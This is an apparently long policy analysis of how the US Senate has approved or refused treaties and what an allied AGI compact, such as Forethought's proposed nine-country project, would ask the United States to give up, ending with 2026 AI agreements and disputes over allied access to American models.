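The executive branch has already rejected a milder limit than the NATO law. In 2019 Congress required four months' notice before any move to leave the Open Skies Treaty. The administration did not wait, and the Justice Department concluded that the requirement interfered with the President's "exclusive authority to execute treaties and to conduct diplomacy", as Nevitt and Patel report. The same argument would apply to the NATO law. A court might reject it, but a lawsuit could take years. In the meantime, a President could reduce American forces in Europe without leaving the treaty.

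An AGI compact with a similar clause would therefore be safer than one that relied only on the Senate's consent, but still not secure. Presidents stopped WTO appeals without leaving the organisation, so the compact would also need to prevent a President from cutting off allies' access without withdrawing.

### Comparing thousands of agreements

The individual cases are too few to show whether Senate consent itself makes agreements last, but an earlier draft of *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, an article by the legal scholar Nyarko, covers 7,966 treaties and executive agreements. All of them appeared in the State Department's annual list, *Treaties in Force*, between 1982 and 2012. Nyarko treated an agreement as ended when it dropped off the list, and he used the statistical methods that medical researchers use to compare how long patients survive.

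Nyarko found that treaties lasted significantly longer than executive agreements, even after he allowed for the subject, the partner country, the President in office and whether the President's party controlled Congress. In the published article, he draws the same conclusion about agreements that rest on a statute. He argues that winning the votes of two-thirds of the Senate takes a President time and political effort, so choosing that route shows other governments that the President is serious.

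In *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, Koremenos (2019) objected that Nyarko had left out how long each agreement was meant to last. Many executive agreements are short on purpose. Between 1957 and 1967, the United States and Taiwan made four agreements on surplus American crops, each replacing the last as supplies and prices changed. Nyarko's method would count every replacement as a failure, although the cooperation lasted a decade.

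Fixed end dates alone could make treaties look more durable than executive agreements. Suppose 100 treaties have no end date, and 1% of those still in force end each year. Of 100 executive agreements, 50 also have no end date and end at the same rate, while the other 50 expire after three years. After ten years, about 90 treaties and 45 executive agreements remain. The treaties look twice as durable, but only because the three-year agreements expired as planned.

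Koremenos has some evidence that real agreements follow this pattern. In her random sample of 234 international agreements, 76 included the United States. Among those, executive agreements were far more likely than treaties to have a fixed term and to deal with subjects where conditions could change unpredictably. Her sample shows that the omission is serious, but not that Nyarko's result would disappear if he corrected it.

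His data have two other limits that matter for an AGI agreement. They stop in 2012, before the Paris Agreement and Trump's withdrawals. They also record whether an agreement is on the list, not whether the United States complies with it, so the WTO agreement would still count as a survivor today. Koremenos adds that some treaties, such as the UN convention against racial discrimination, last because they require so little.

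She found that a fixed term suits agreements about uncertain subjects, because governments can accept tight limits for a few years when they know they will renegotiate. The Intelsat agreement of 1964 worked this way and promised new talks within a few years. AGI is very hard to predict, so her finding suggests a fixed term for an AGI compact. Allies who feared an American exit would still want a firm promise about their access after the term ended.

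### How Congress has resisted

Members of Congress have tried to limit the agreements that Presidents make without them, mostly by demanding information. After senators discovered secret commitments from the Vietnam War era, Congress passed a law in 1972 requiring Presidents to send it the text of every executive agreement within 60 days, in secret if necessary. Under such a rule, Roosevelt could not lawfully have kept the Quebec Agreement from Congress for years.

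Amendments passed in December 2022 tightened the law by requiring the State Department to report to Congress every month, with the text of each agreement and the legal authority for it, and generally to publish binding agreements within 120 days of their taking effect. The rules would also cover a new non-binding deal like the one with Iran, but they exempt some defence and intelligence commitments, so an early understanding with allies about military AI could go unreported. None of these rules lets Congress block an agreement.

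Trade has caused the sharpest disputes. The law that let Congress vote on trade agreements without amending them expired in 2021, and Presidents have since made several without asking Congress to approve them. In December 2022 members of the Senate Finance Committee wrote to Biden that using sole executive agreements for broad trade commitments interferes with Congress's constitutional authority. His administration still signed one with Taiwan the following June. Biden had said the agreement did not need Congress's approval, but in July 2023 Congress responded by passing a law that approved it and set conditions for any later ones. Trump announced tariff deals with Britain and the European Union in 2025 without a vote in Congress.

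Before negotiators finish an agreement, some senators want to settle whether it must go to the Senate as a treaty. Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) began negotiating an agreement on preparing for pandemics in 2021, and in May 2024 all 49 Republican senators urged Biden to submit any such agreement as a treaty. The WHO's members adopted their agreement in May 2025 without the United States, which was leaving the organisation. The next month Ron Johnson, a Wisconsin Republican, introduced a bill that would require any such agreement to be submitted as a treaty, according to congress.wiki, and the bill was still with the Foreign Relations Committee in early 2026. Senators could introduce a similar bill on AGI as soon as talks with allies became public. If 34 senators supported it, they would also have enough votes to defeat the treaty.

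## Which political conditions separate the treaties that passed from those that did not?

A President has to keep the number of opposing senators below 34, and people who study or lobby the Senate have suggested many conditions that help. Nine of these conditions, listed by short name in the table, can be checked against twelve of the treaties already described.

- Veto: the United States can block the decisions of any body that runs the treaty, or its vote counts for more than others'.
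- Exit: the United States can leave on a year's notice or less.
- Others: the treaty makes other countries change their conduct more than the United States.
- Threat: the members face a common foreign enemy.
- Senators: leading senators helped to shape the text, as far as the histories record.
- Backing: the armed forces or the affected industry supported the treaty.
- Parties: senior senators of both parties supported it. "Part" means that those of one party were divided.
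- Terms: the President accepted conditions, or promised something in return for votes.
- Home: no foreign body gains authority over people or sites inside the United States.

| Treaty and result | Veto | Exit | Others | Threat | Senators | Backing | Parties | Terms | Home |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Approved** | | | | | | | | | |
| UN Charter, 89–2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Part | Yes | – | Yes | No | Yes |
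| North Atlantic Treaty, 82–13 | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Part | No | Yes |
| Montreal Protocol, 83–0 | Part | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Part |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 74–26 | No | Yes | Part | No | No | Yes | Part | Yes | No |
| New START, 71–26 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Part | Yes | Part | Yes | No |
| Finland and Sweden in NATO, 95–1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
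| Kigali Amendment, 69–27 | Part | Yes | Part | No | No | Yes | Part | Yes | Part |
| **Refused or shelved** | | | | | | | | | |
| Treaty of Versailles, 49–35 | Part | No | No | No | No | – | No | No | Part |
| SALT II, no vote | Yes | Yes | No | No | Part | Yes | No | Part | Yes |
| Comprehensive Test Ban, 48–51 | No | Yes | Part | No | No | Part | No | Part | No |
| Law of the Sea Convention, no vote | Part | Yes | Part | No | No | Yes | Part | Yes | No |
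| Disabilities convention, 61–38 | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Part | Yes | Part |

The entries are judgements, and a reader could dispute several. For example, Versailles gets "Part" for a veto because the League's Council needed unanimity but Article 10 bound the United States whatever the Council did.

### Going through the conditions

An American veto seems to matter most when a treaty could lead to war. The UN Charter and the North Atlantic Treaty both let the United States decide whether to fight. Moravcsik's *Why Is U.S. Human Rights Policy So Unilateralist?* adds that Washington also guards its large share of votes in the International Monetary Fund. Yet the Senate approved the chemical weapons ban, which gives the United States no veto, and a veto over seabed mining rules was not enough to win Senate approval for the Law of the Sea Convention.

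Easy exit terms made no visible difference to whether a treaty passed. The United States could have left any of the four treaties that stalled or failed after 1978 on a year's notice or less. The North Atlantic Treaty won 82 votes even though no member could leave for the first 20 years. Schlesinger objected to the permanence of the test ban even though it had an exit clause. Senators who think like him probably expect that a President would find leaving too embarrassing, so the right to leave does not reassure them.

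It also made little difference whether a treaty required more change from other countries than from the United States. The disabilities convention required almost nothing new of the United States and still failed. Easier terms for other countries can hurt a treaty's chances, as they did with Kyoto, but the Montreal Protocol gave developing countries easier terms and passed unanimously.

A common enemy helped in both NATO votes, but it was not enough to get the 1919 promise to defend France against Germany to the Senate floor. Fear of an enemy can also hurt a treaty. The Soviet threat won votes for NATO in 1949 but lost Carter votes for SALT II, which was an agreement with the Soviet Union.

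Connally and Vandenberg could defend the UN Charter because they had helped to write it. Carter's officials tried a similar approach with SALT II, but it failed. To win over Henry Jackson, a Democratic senator known for his hard line on Moscow, they let his protégé, General Edward Rowny, join the negotiating team. Rowny resigned just before the signing, and Jackson compared the treaty to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich.

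Every approved treaty in which the military or an industry had a clear interest had that group's support. SALT II, the Law of the Sea Convention and the disabilities convention had such support too, but the Senate did not approve them, so it may be necessary but is not sufficient. Concessions by the President show a similar pattern. The four most recent approvals all included some, but so did the resolutions for the Law of the Sea and disabilities conventions. Wilson is the only President in the table who refused to bargain. The UN Charter and the North Atlantic Treaty needed no conditions because the negotiators had already put the senators' main demands into the text.

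Foreign authority on American soil has been less of an obstacle than senators' speeches suggest. The Senate let foreign inspectors into chemical plants in 1997 and Russian inspectors onto American missile bases in 2010. SALT II allowed no such inspections and still did not pass. Senators seem to accept inspectors more readily than tribunals or expert committees, perhaps because a treaty can list what an inspector may do.

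The remaining condition is support from senior senators of both parties. The three treaties with a clear "Yes" all passed, the three with a "No" all failed, and the six in between split four to two. This is the only condition with no exception, but it also comes closest to describing the vote itself.

### The cost of refusing

The Law of the Sea Convention should have passed if these conditions decided the outcome. It does at least as well as the Chemical Weapons Convention on all nine conditions, and better on the veto. It differs from the Kigali Amendment only in giving foreign bodies more authority.

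In *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, Putnam (1988) describes a President as playing two games at once, one with foreign governments and one with the people at home who must approve the result. He calls the agreements that would win approval at home the "win-set". A deal is possible only if all the countries' win-sets overlap.

Suppose the United States and its allies are deciding the American share of votes in a joint organisation, and the allies will accept any share up to 70%.

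| Senators needed | Smallest American share they would accept | Possible deals |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 50% | 50% to 70% |
| Two-thirds | 60% | 60% to 70% |
| Nine-tenths | 75% | None |

The two-thirds rule rules out the deals that are worst for the United States, so American negotiators can use it as leverage. During talks on returning the Panama Canal, the Secretary of State repeatedly warned the Panamanians that the treaty had to satisfy 67 senators. But a stricter rule can leave no deal that both sides would accept. It also makes other governments wary, because a President may promise something in good faith and then fail to get it approved, which Putnam calls involuntary defection.

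Senators choose between an agreement and no agreement, so Putnam argues that the win-set, the range of agreements that could be ratified, shrinks when having no agreement would do little harm. This explains the Senate's record better than any of the nine conditions does. If the Senate had refused the chemical weapons ban, the treaty would have taken effect anyway and American companies would have lost exports. The ozone treaties also restricted trade with countries outside them. By the time senators voted on New START, inspections of Russian forces under START I had ended, and refusal would have left the United States without any. The country lost less without the treaties that did not pass. The Navy was already using the Law of the Sea rules, the testing moratorium would continue without the test ban, and American law already protected disabled Americans.

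The twelve cases fit well with the idea that the Senate approves treaties when refusing them would have serious consequences, but such a pattern is easy to find when one already knows the results. Two cases outside the table also fit, since senators risked little by refusing the World Court in 1935 or opposing Kyoto in 1997. The human rights treaties of the early 1990s do not fit, because the Senate approved them even though refusing would have had almost no consequences for the country at home.

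Putnam argues that publicity can narrow the range of agreements that could win ratification, because it draws in people who have little to lose if talks fail. Wilson instead counted on publicity in 1919, when he toured the country to build support for the League of Nations.

### Why hawks win approval more cheaply

President Richard Nixon could open relations with communist China in 1972 partly because nobody suspected him of being soft on communism. In *The Ratification Premium*, Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018) asked whether hawks have a similar advantage in arms control. They define a hawk as a politician who would give up more consumption at home for military strength, and a dove as one who would give up less. They conclude that doves can also win approval for arms control, but have to make larger concessions to get it.

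Their argument starts with a formula for how satisfied a politician is with a given level of military spending:

Satisfaction = (1 − m) + g × m ÷ (m + f)

Here m is the share of national resources the country spends on its forces, f is the adversary's share, and g is how much the politician values power abroad compared with consumption at home. A hawk has a higher g. Suppose both countries spend 25%, and a treaty would cut both to 16%. The adversary might keep the bargain or might cheat by staying at 25%. With invented values of g, the formula gives these results:

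| President | No treaty | Both cut | Only the United States cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hawkish (g = 1) | 1.25 | 1.34 | 1.23 |
| Dovish (g = 0.64) | 1.07 | 1.16 | 1.09 |

A more hawkish President loses if the adversary cheats, so he signs only if he expects it to comply. Senators, who have less information, can therefore trust his signature. A dovish President gains from the treaty even if the adversary cheats, because he wanted to spend less anyway, so senators can't judge from his signature whether the treaty is safe.

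A dovish President can solve this problem by winning over a defence specialist in the Senate who has access to the same intelligence. That senator is usually more hawkish than most colleagues and can demand concessions in return for supporting the treaty. Other senators can believe the endorsement even when they know about the concessions, because the specialist would have demanded far more to back a treaty that the adversary was likely to break. The concession is usually military spending that the treaty does not limit. An unrelated favour, such as a new road in the senator's state, would look improper and would not make the treaty safer.

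Kreps and colleagues compared two pairs of treaties. The Senate passed Nixon's 1972 SALT I agreements, which limited long-range missiles and the defences against them, by 88 to 2. Nixon promised the Joint Chiefs a new submarine and a new bomber, which his adviser Henry Kissinger later said the administration had been "determined to do anyway". Carter, who had cancelled that bomber and spoken of eliminating nuclear weapons, had a harder time with SALT II. Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat respected on defence, wanted military spending to grow by at least 4% to 5% a year, not the 3% Carter had requested. Carter conceded about 4% on 12 December 1979, but two weeks later the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan ended the treaty's chances. Kreps and colleagues cite the political scientist Dan Caldwell, who thought the Senate would have approved SALT II in August 1979, though the Congressional Research Service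 was less hopeful.

The other pair followed the Cold War. George W. Bush's Moscow Treaty of 2002 limited deployed warheads but relied on an older treaty for inspections, which John Kerry called a "gaping hole". The Senate approved it 95 to 0. Obama's New START set broadly similar limits and had its own inspections, yet it won only 71 votes, even after he promised $85 billion for the nuclear weapons complex. Before Bob Corker agreed to support the treaty, Obama's officials had at least 30 exchanges with Jon Kyl, who ultimately voted no. Michael McFaul, an Obama adviser, told Kreps that senators did not trust Obama to have made the best deal, whereas Bush could have asked them to trust him.

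The theory also helps explain the outcomes of the two weapons bans. George H. W. Bush's administration signed the Chemical Weapons Convention, and Clinton, a Democrat, later won Senate approval for it. Clinton's own administration signed the test ban, and no leading Republican on defence endorsed it. The six safeguards were meant to win support, but nobody with influence over the undecided senators had agreed to back the treaty in exchange for them.

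Four cases are weak evidence, and other things changed between them. By 2010 Russia had invaded Georgia, and New START's inspections gave critics more to examine than the Moscow Treaty had. The article lists 15 American-Soviet and American-Russian agreements and wider nuclear treaties. Republican Presidents signed nine, all of which were eventually approved, and Democrats signed six, of which four passed. If the President's party made no difference, both failures would still fall to Democrats about 14% of the time by chance. The article finds no significant difference in approval rates. Its claim is about what a President must concede to win approval, and the case histories are better evidence for that than the count.

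The theory concerns treaties with adversaries. Senators considering a treaty with allies would worry less about cheating than about whether the allies could keep secrets or would expect too much. A President known for protecting American technology might calm those worries more easily, but nobody has tested whether the theory applies to allies.

### Opponents who care more

Presidents have no weapons programme to offer senators in return for votes on human rights treaties. *Explaining the Paradox of American Human Rights Policy* (Moravcsik 2003) gives four reasons why the United States accepts fewer of these treaties than other rich democracies do.

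- It is powerful enough to promote human rights abroad without joining.
- Its democracy is stable, so its citizens do not need a foreign court to protect it.
- It has a well-organised conservative minority that disagrees with much of what the treaties contain.
- Its institutions, especially the two-thirds rule, let a minority stop a treaty.

Other countries have some of these features, but Moravcsik argues that the United States is the only advanced democracy with all four. He rejects the popular explanation that Americans dislike foreign rules on principle, because many groups that oppose human rights tribunals support binding rulings on trade. The 76 senators who voted to join the World Trade Organization fit his argument.

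The minority is strong partly because it cares so much. Moravcsik reports that letters to Congress about the Convention on the Rights of the Child ran 100 to 1 against it. Most other voters pay little attention to treaties. Kreps and colleagues cite a December 2010 poll in which a majority of Americans supported New START, but 83% had heard little or nothing about it. The Monkey Cage's *What Good is a UN Human Rights Treaty?* (2012) applied Moravcsik's explanation to the disabilities convention after its defeat.

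Supporters of that convention also gave opponents grounds to fear that it would lead to new American laws. They had told senators that joining would change no American law, but days after the vote Human Rights Watch (2012) said it hoped joining would lead policymakers to pass further laws, with advice from the treaty's experts.

Democrats held at least 55 Senate seats for six of the seven approvals of major human rights treaties that Moravcsik counts. He claims this was true of all seven, but his table lists 55 Democrats for the Genocide Convention in 1986, when Republicans controlled the Senate by 53 to 47. Democrats held at least 55 seats in half of the Congresses he counted, so if party strength made no difference, six or more of the seven approvals would fall in those Congresses about 6% of the time. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because four of the six approvals came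 between 1990 and 1994, from many of the same senators.

Later events are consistent with his pattern. Democrats and their independent allies had 53 seats when the disabilities convention failed in 2012. They had 55 in 2014, when the committee approved it again, but the full Senate never voted on it again.

### Does party now matter more than content?

Another explanation is that the parties have moved so far apart that most Republicans will refuse almost any treaty from a Democratic President, whatever it contains. If so, all nine conditions are secondary. The strongest evidence is that every Republican who voted supported Bush's Moscow Treaty, while about a third supported Obama's similar treaty, New START. The 36 Republicans who signed the 2012 letter also opposed a vote on any treaty before the new Congress met.

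If party outweighed content, Republican support for Democratic Presidents' treaties should have stayed low. It has varied enormously.

| Treaty | Republicans in favour, of those voting yes or no |
|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | 29 of 55 (53%) |
| Comprehensive Test Ban, 1999 | 4 of 54 (7%) |
| New START, 2010 | 13 of 39 (33%) |
| Disabilities convention, 2012 | 8 of 46 (17%) |
| Finland and Sweden in NATO, August 2022 | All but one |
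| Kigali Amendment, September 2022 | 21 of 48 (44%) |

The two votes in 2022, on admitting Finland and Sweden to NATO and on the Kigali Amendment, are the best test. The same senators voted under the same President, less than two months apart and shortly before an election, but Republican support fell by more than half between the first vote and the second. Party loyalty can hardly have changed in that time, so the difference must come mostly from the treaties. Russia's invasion of Ukraine gave senators a reason to admit Finland and Sweden, while the Kigali Amendment divided Republicans over regulation and China.

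Party still matters, because it sets how many senators a President has to win over. Kreps and colleagues argue that polarisation means a President must give more in return for an endorsement, and that a Democratic President may decide against this and use an executive agreement instead. They also warn that it is hard to tell partisan opposition from sincere hawkishness, since both lead to the same vote.

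The 2022 votes are weaker evidence that a new kind of limit could pass. The United States was already committed through NATO to defend 29 other countries, and an American statute already required the cuts in the Kigali Amendment. New START largely renewed inspections that senators had accepted before. The last treaty in the table to introduce a new kind of foreign authority was the chemical weapons ban of 1997, which 29 Republicans voted for.

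### Necessary, helpful or neither

Support from senior senators in both parties comes closest to being necessary for passage. Presidents now need the other party's votes, and Roosevelt lost the World Court vote even though his own party held two-thirds of the seats. In the table, all three treaties with clear support passed and all three with clear opposition failed, a split that would happen by chance only about 2% of the time. But senior senators may also back a treaty because they expect it to pass, which may explain part of this pattern.

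Backing from the military or the affected industry also looks necessary, since every approved treaty to which the question applies had it. A treaty that promises to defend other countries probably also needs to leave the United States in control of how its forces are used, although the evidence for this comes mainly from the League, the UN Charter and NATO.

Concessions, senators' help with the text and limits on foreign authority make approval easier but are not essential. Concessions probably become essential once many senators have doubts, because no President since 1945 has won a close vote in the table without making any. A common enemy also helps. Both treaties with a clear one passed, but two treaties picked at random from these twelve would both have passed about 32% of the time. An easy exit and heavier duties for other countries show no relation to whether a treaty passed.

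These judgements could easily change. With nine conditions and only twelve cases, a neat pattern could arise by chance, and the twelve are not a random sample. The findings that some conditions are unnecessary are firmer, since one good counterexample is enough to establish each. Serious consequences for refusing a treaty are the most promising addition to the list, and the next treaty to reach the floor with wide support but no penalty for staying out would be a fair test.

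## What would an allied AGI compact ask the United States to give up?

How much an AGI compact would limit American freedom depends on its clauses. The most detailed proposal is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note with a draft treaty in plain English. Forethought wants a plan ready in case political opinion changes suddenly, but it describes the note as work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong.

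### A joint project with nine founders

Under the plan, nine countries would build AGI together. Five of them (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence as the Five Eyes. The other four (Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea) are essential to making advanced chips. Taiwan is too, but Forethought would leave it out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join. Other countries and very large companies could buy shares.

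The project would pay one or more companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, to build AGI. It would fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. Training is the computation that sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

Members would agree to stop training frontier AI on their own. Under the draft treaty, a member would need the project's approval for any training run of more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. It would also have to let the project verify that the new model could not do much of the work of AI research. The project could change the limit later.

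Forethought has two main reasons for wanting a monopoly. A project far ahead of its rivals could pause for months to deal with a danger without losing its lead. And if several democracies shared control of the most powerful AI, no single country could easily use it to dominate the others. Forethought concedes that a joint project would be more bureaucratic than a purely American one, and that involving more governments would make secrets harder to keep.

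### Who would decide?

Countries would vote in proportion to their shares, while companies could own shares but not vote. The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other eight founders 15% between them. Later members could buy another 23% in stages. The last 10% would go to countries "in good standing", which mainly means not training frontier AI without permission.

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, including which company to hire, what principles the AI must follow and when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes. The United States could block any of these because it would always have more than a third of the votes. Whether it could also make them alone depends on how many other countries hold voting shares, as this calculation from Forethought's figures shows.

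| Who holds voting shares | American share of the votes | Could the United States make major decisions alone? |
|---|---|---|
| The nine founders only | 78% | Yes |
| Founders, and countries that have bought half of the 23% | 66% | No |
| Founders, and countries that have bought all of the 23% | 58% | No |
| The same, if the reserved 10% also carries votes | 52% | No |

The draft treaty's only requirement for major decisions is a two-thirds vote. The allies would therefore have no check on the United States at the start, when the project would be choosing its company and its principles. Intelsat's members had more power in 1964, since the American company needed some of their votes for important decisions from the first day. Forethought's summary of the plan adds a second requirement, that two-thirds of the founders also agree. The United States would then need the support of five of its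 eight partners.

The training limit also favours the United States. The draft does not list approving a member's training run as a major decision, so the American majority could apparently license American companies without any ally's agreement, while an ally that wanted to train its own model would need American votes.

### Guarding against an American takeover

The strongest limits Forethought proposes for the United States are technical. Half of the project's computing power would be on American territory and half in other founding countries. The leaders of all the founding countries would have access to "kill switches" that could shut the data centres down. If the technology allows it, the project would also encrypt the model's weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could use them unless six of the nine founders agreed. Forethought wants these measures in case the United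 States tries to seize the data centres once AGI exists.

Britain's wartime veto over the atomic bomb is the nearest precedent, but it was only a promise that an American President could have broken. A kill switch would work without American cooperation. Forethought does not specify whether one founder could use it alone. If one founder could, New Zealand could turn off data centres in Texas, and a spy with access to any founder's controls might be able to do the same. The United States would also have to decide whether its armed forces could rely on a system that an ally could disable in a crisis.

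Forethought thinks the United States might accept such terms to share costs, recruit foreign scientists and secure its supply of chips. Allies could also pressure it. The Netherlands could withhold the machines that make advanced chips, and others could close their markets to American AI or stop their citizens from working on it. These threats would give the United States more to lose by refusing, which seems to have helped earlier treaties through the Senate. But Forethought admits they are far from what governments would do today. It expects them to become credible if leaders believe AI is about to start improving itself very quickly, but thinks American leaders are more likely to see AI as comparable to electricity or the internet.

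### What each clause would cost

The plan includes all four kinds of sovereignty cost: rules, inspections, shared decisions and payments.

| Cost | What the United States would accept | Closest precedent | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | No frontier training without approval | Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | The Senate refused it |
| Inspections | Outside checks on how American companies train large models | Chemical Weapons Convention | The Senate approved it with 28 conditions |
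| Shared decisions | Two-thirds votes on major questions | Intelsat, 1964 | Congress authorised it by statute |
| Shared decisions | Allied control over weights and data centres | Britain's veto over the bomb, 1943 | Roosevelt granted it without Congress, and Britain lost it in 1948 |
| Payments | About half of the project's costs | Intelsat's quotas | Congress authorised the system by statute |
| Payments | A tenth of the shares for countries that need not invest | Article 82 of the Law of the Sea Convention | The Senate has never voted on it |

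The training rule resembles the test ban because it would stop the United States from freely using a capability in which it leads. It is milder in that American engineers would still train models inside the project. The draft treaty is also interim, like the first Intelsat agreement. Members would have to replace it within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first, so Schlesinger's complaint that the test ban was permanent would not apply.

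Under a second rule, countries in good standing would receive a commitment that nobody would use AI, or the capabilities it produces, to violate their sovereignty. Even a hostile government could qualify if it had not trained a large model or attacked a member, and the commitment might then prevent American intelligence agencies from using AI to break into its computers.

The payments would be much larger than any the Senate has accepted in a weapons treaty. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. A 52% US share would be $520 billion, whereas senators capped the regular annual payment under the Chemical Weapons Convention at $25 million. However, the money would be an investment that entitled the United States to a matching share of any profits.

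The reserved shares would pay other countries without requiring any investment from them. Half of that 10% would be split equally among countries and half in proportion to population. If the project paid out $100 billion of profit in a year and all of about 190 countries were in good standing, China, with about a sixth of the world's people, would receive around $850 million. Supporters could say that China would have given up training its own frontier models in return. Most of the other recipients could not have trained one anyway, so critics could fairly compare their share to the seabed payments that senators attacked in 2007.

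### Plans that ask for less

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed a model called open global investment, which would leave AGI to private companies but let people and governments around the world buy shares in them. He suggests limiting any one foreign country's stake to perhaps 20% and spreading data centres across several countries. The United States would keep its power to regulate the companies, check their staff and block unsafe products. It would give up the freedom to nationalise them, impose special taxes on them or force foreign shareholders to sell.

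Bostrom argues mainly that his shareholding plan would be faster, because company law and property rights already exist, while a new international body could take years to set up. The plan resembles Comsat, which also sold shares to the public, and the investment treaties in which the United States promises not to seize foreigners' property without compensation. Its weakness for allies is that owning shares gives them no right to use the product. Bostrom expects that the American government might restrict sales of the best AI abroad for security reasons.

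Another possibility is monitored access, in which allies would use American models over the internet while the weights stayed in America. Allies would have to protect the models from theft and let the United States monitor how they were used. This resembles the agreements on civil nuclear energy, in which the United States supplies material on strict conditions. The United States would give up little except the freedom to cut off an ally that had kept the rules.

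Allies could also build their own models, which Forethought calls an "Airbus for AGI", after the European aircraft maker. Forethought treats the idea mainly as a threat that would improve the allies' bargaining position. Britain's nuclear tests helped it regain American nuclear cooperation in 1958. An allied project would not need American consent, but it would take a lot of money and chips.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, has drafted a different kind of agreement, in which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop that development and monitor the chips it requires. There would be no AGI to share, so the nearest precedents are the arms control treaties with Moscow, which depended on checking that a rival was not cheating.

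### What Washington has signed

The United States has endorsed several international statements on AI since 2024, but none requires it to share a model or obey a joint decision.

| Agreement | Other parties | Legal form |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe AI convention, signed September 2024 | Mostly European countries, with Canada, Japan and Israel | A binding treaty that the United States has not ratified and that was not in force in September 2026 |
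| Pax Silica Declaration, December 2025 | Five partners at first, about 24 members by June 2026 | Non-binding commitment |
| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | Nine partners | Non-binding commitment, judging by its wording |
| Super Intelligence Dialogue, September 2026 | China | Political arrangement for talks and incident warnings |
| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | China | Spoken understanding, which each side has described differently |

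The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, drafted the first of these. According to Irish Tech News' *Council of Europe first ever global treaty on AI*, the United States was one of the convention's ten original signatories. The convention aims to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three by Council of Europe members. The European Union ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). In September, Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) reported that nobody else had.

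Signing still has some effect, because signatories must not act to defeat a treaty's purpose. Portfolio cites the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning it is binding in form but for now mainly lets governments show what they support. The convention resembles the disabilities treaty more than an AGI compact. It would set up a conference of member governments to interpret its terms and would not involve sharing any technology.

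Pax Silica is closer to an alliance on AI. The State Department leads this initiative, in which friendly countries cooperate on chips, minerals, energy and data centres. In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, members promised to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" for all the technologies of the AI economy, and the document lists the most advanced AI models among the areas for partnership. A promise to "endeavor" is weak, and no member could enforce it.

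On 15 November 2026 the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) gives the text. The signatories declare a "common understanding" of which technologies and infrastructure need protection and plan working groups on subjects such as supply chains and security. The declaration contains no legal duties and does not specify its legal status. It deals mostly with guarding technology from hostile governments and only a little with sharing it among friendly ones. It uses the Trump administration's preferred term, "super intelligence" (SI), which, according to a footnote, means artificial intelligence for some signatories.

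Australia, Britain, Japan and South Korea were the only four of the eight allies in Forethought's founding group to sign the agreement with the United States to secure AI supply chains. Germany and the Netherlands were expected to sign the following week, according to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). The other five signatories, India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, are not in Forethought's group.

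The arrangements with China are looser still. After a summit in Washington in September, the White House announced a channel for reporting incidents and a Super Intelligence Dialogue to discuss risks and benefits (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). The channel was not yet working in mid-November, according to VOA (2026). Trump also said he would not share the technology itself with China. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

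Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in AI's military decisions and that AI should not take major military action on its own. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) compares his account with that of Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, which reported only that Xi had urged the two countries to keep AI under human control, so it is uncertain how much China agreed to. If the two leaders had made Bessent's version binding, it might have counted as a limit on American armaments and needed approval from Congress or the Senate.

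### Two disputes over allied access

In 2026 the United States twice restricted its allies' access to American models. On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it could comply only by turning off both models for every customer.

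Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards against using the model for cyberattacks. It thought the weakness was minor and objected that the government had not followed a fair process set by statute. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known use of export controls of this kind.

Allies received no exemption. On 25 June, with the order still in force, 35 countries signed an American-led declaration on the opportunities of AI. A State Department official told reporters that American dominance and protecting critical technologies were "not mutually exclusive" (The National, *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*, 2026). The next day the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, 2026), which Anthropic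 described as a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The government lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026).

The second dispute concerned Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests new models before their release, by agreement with the companies. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute their newest models until American officials had tested them. An official said the government wanted to secure American systems first, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Anthropic did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model, but the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

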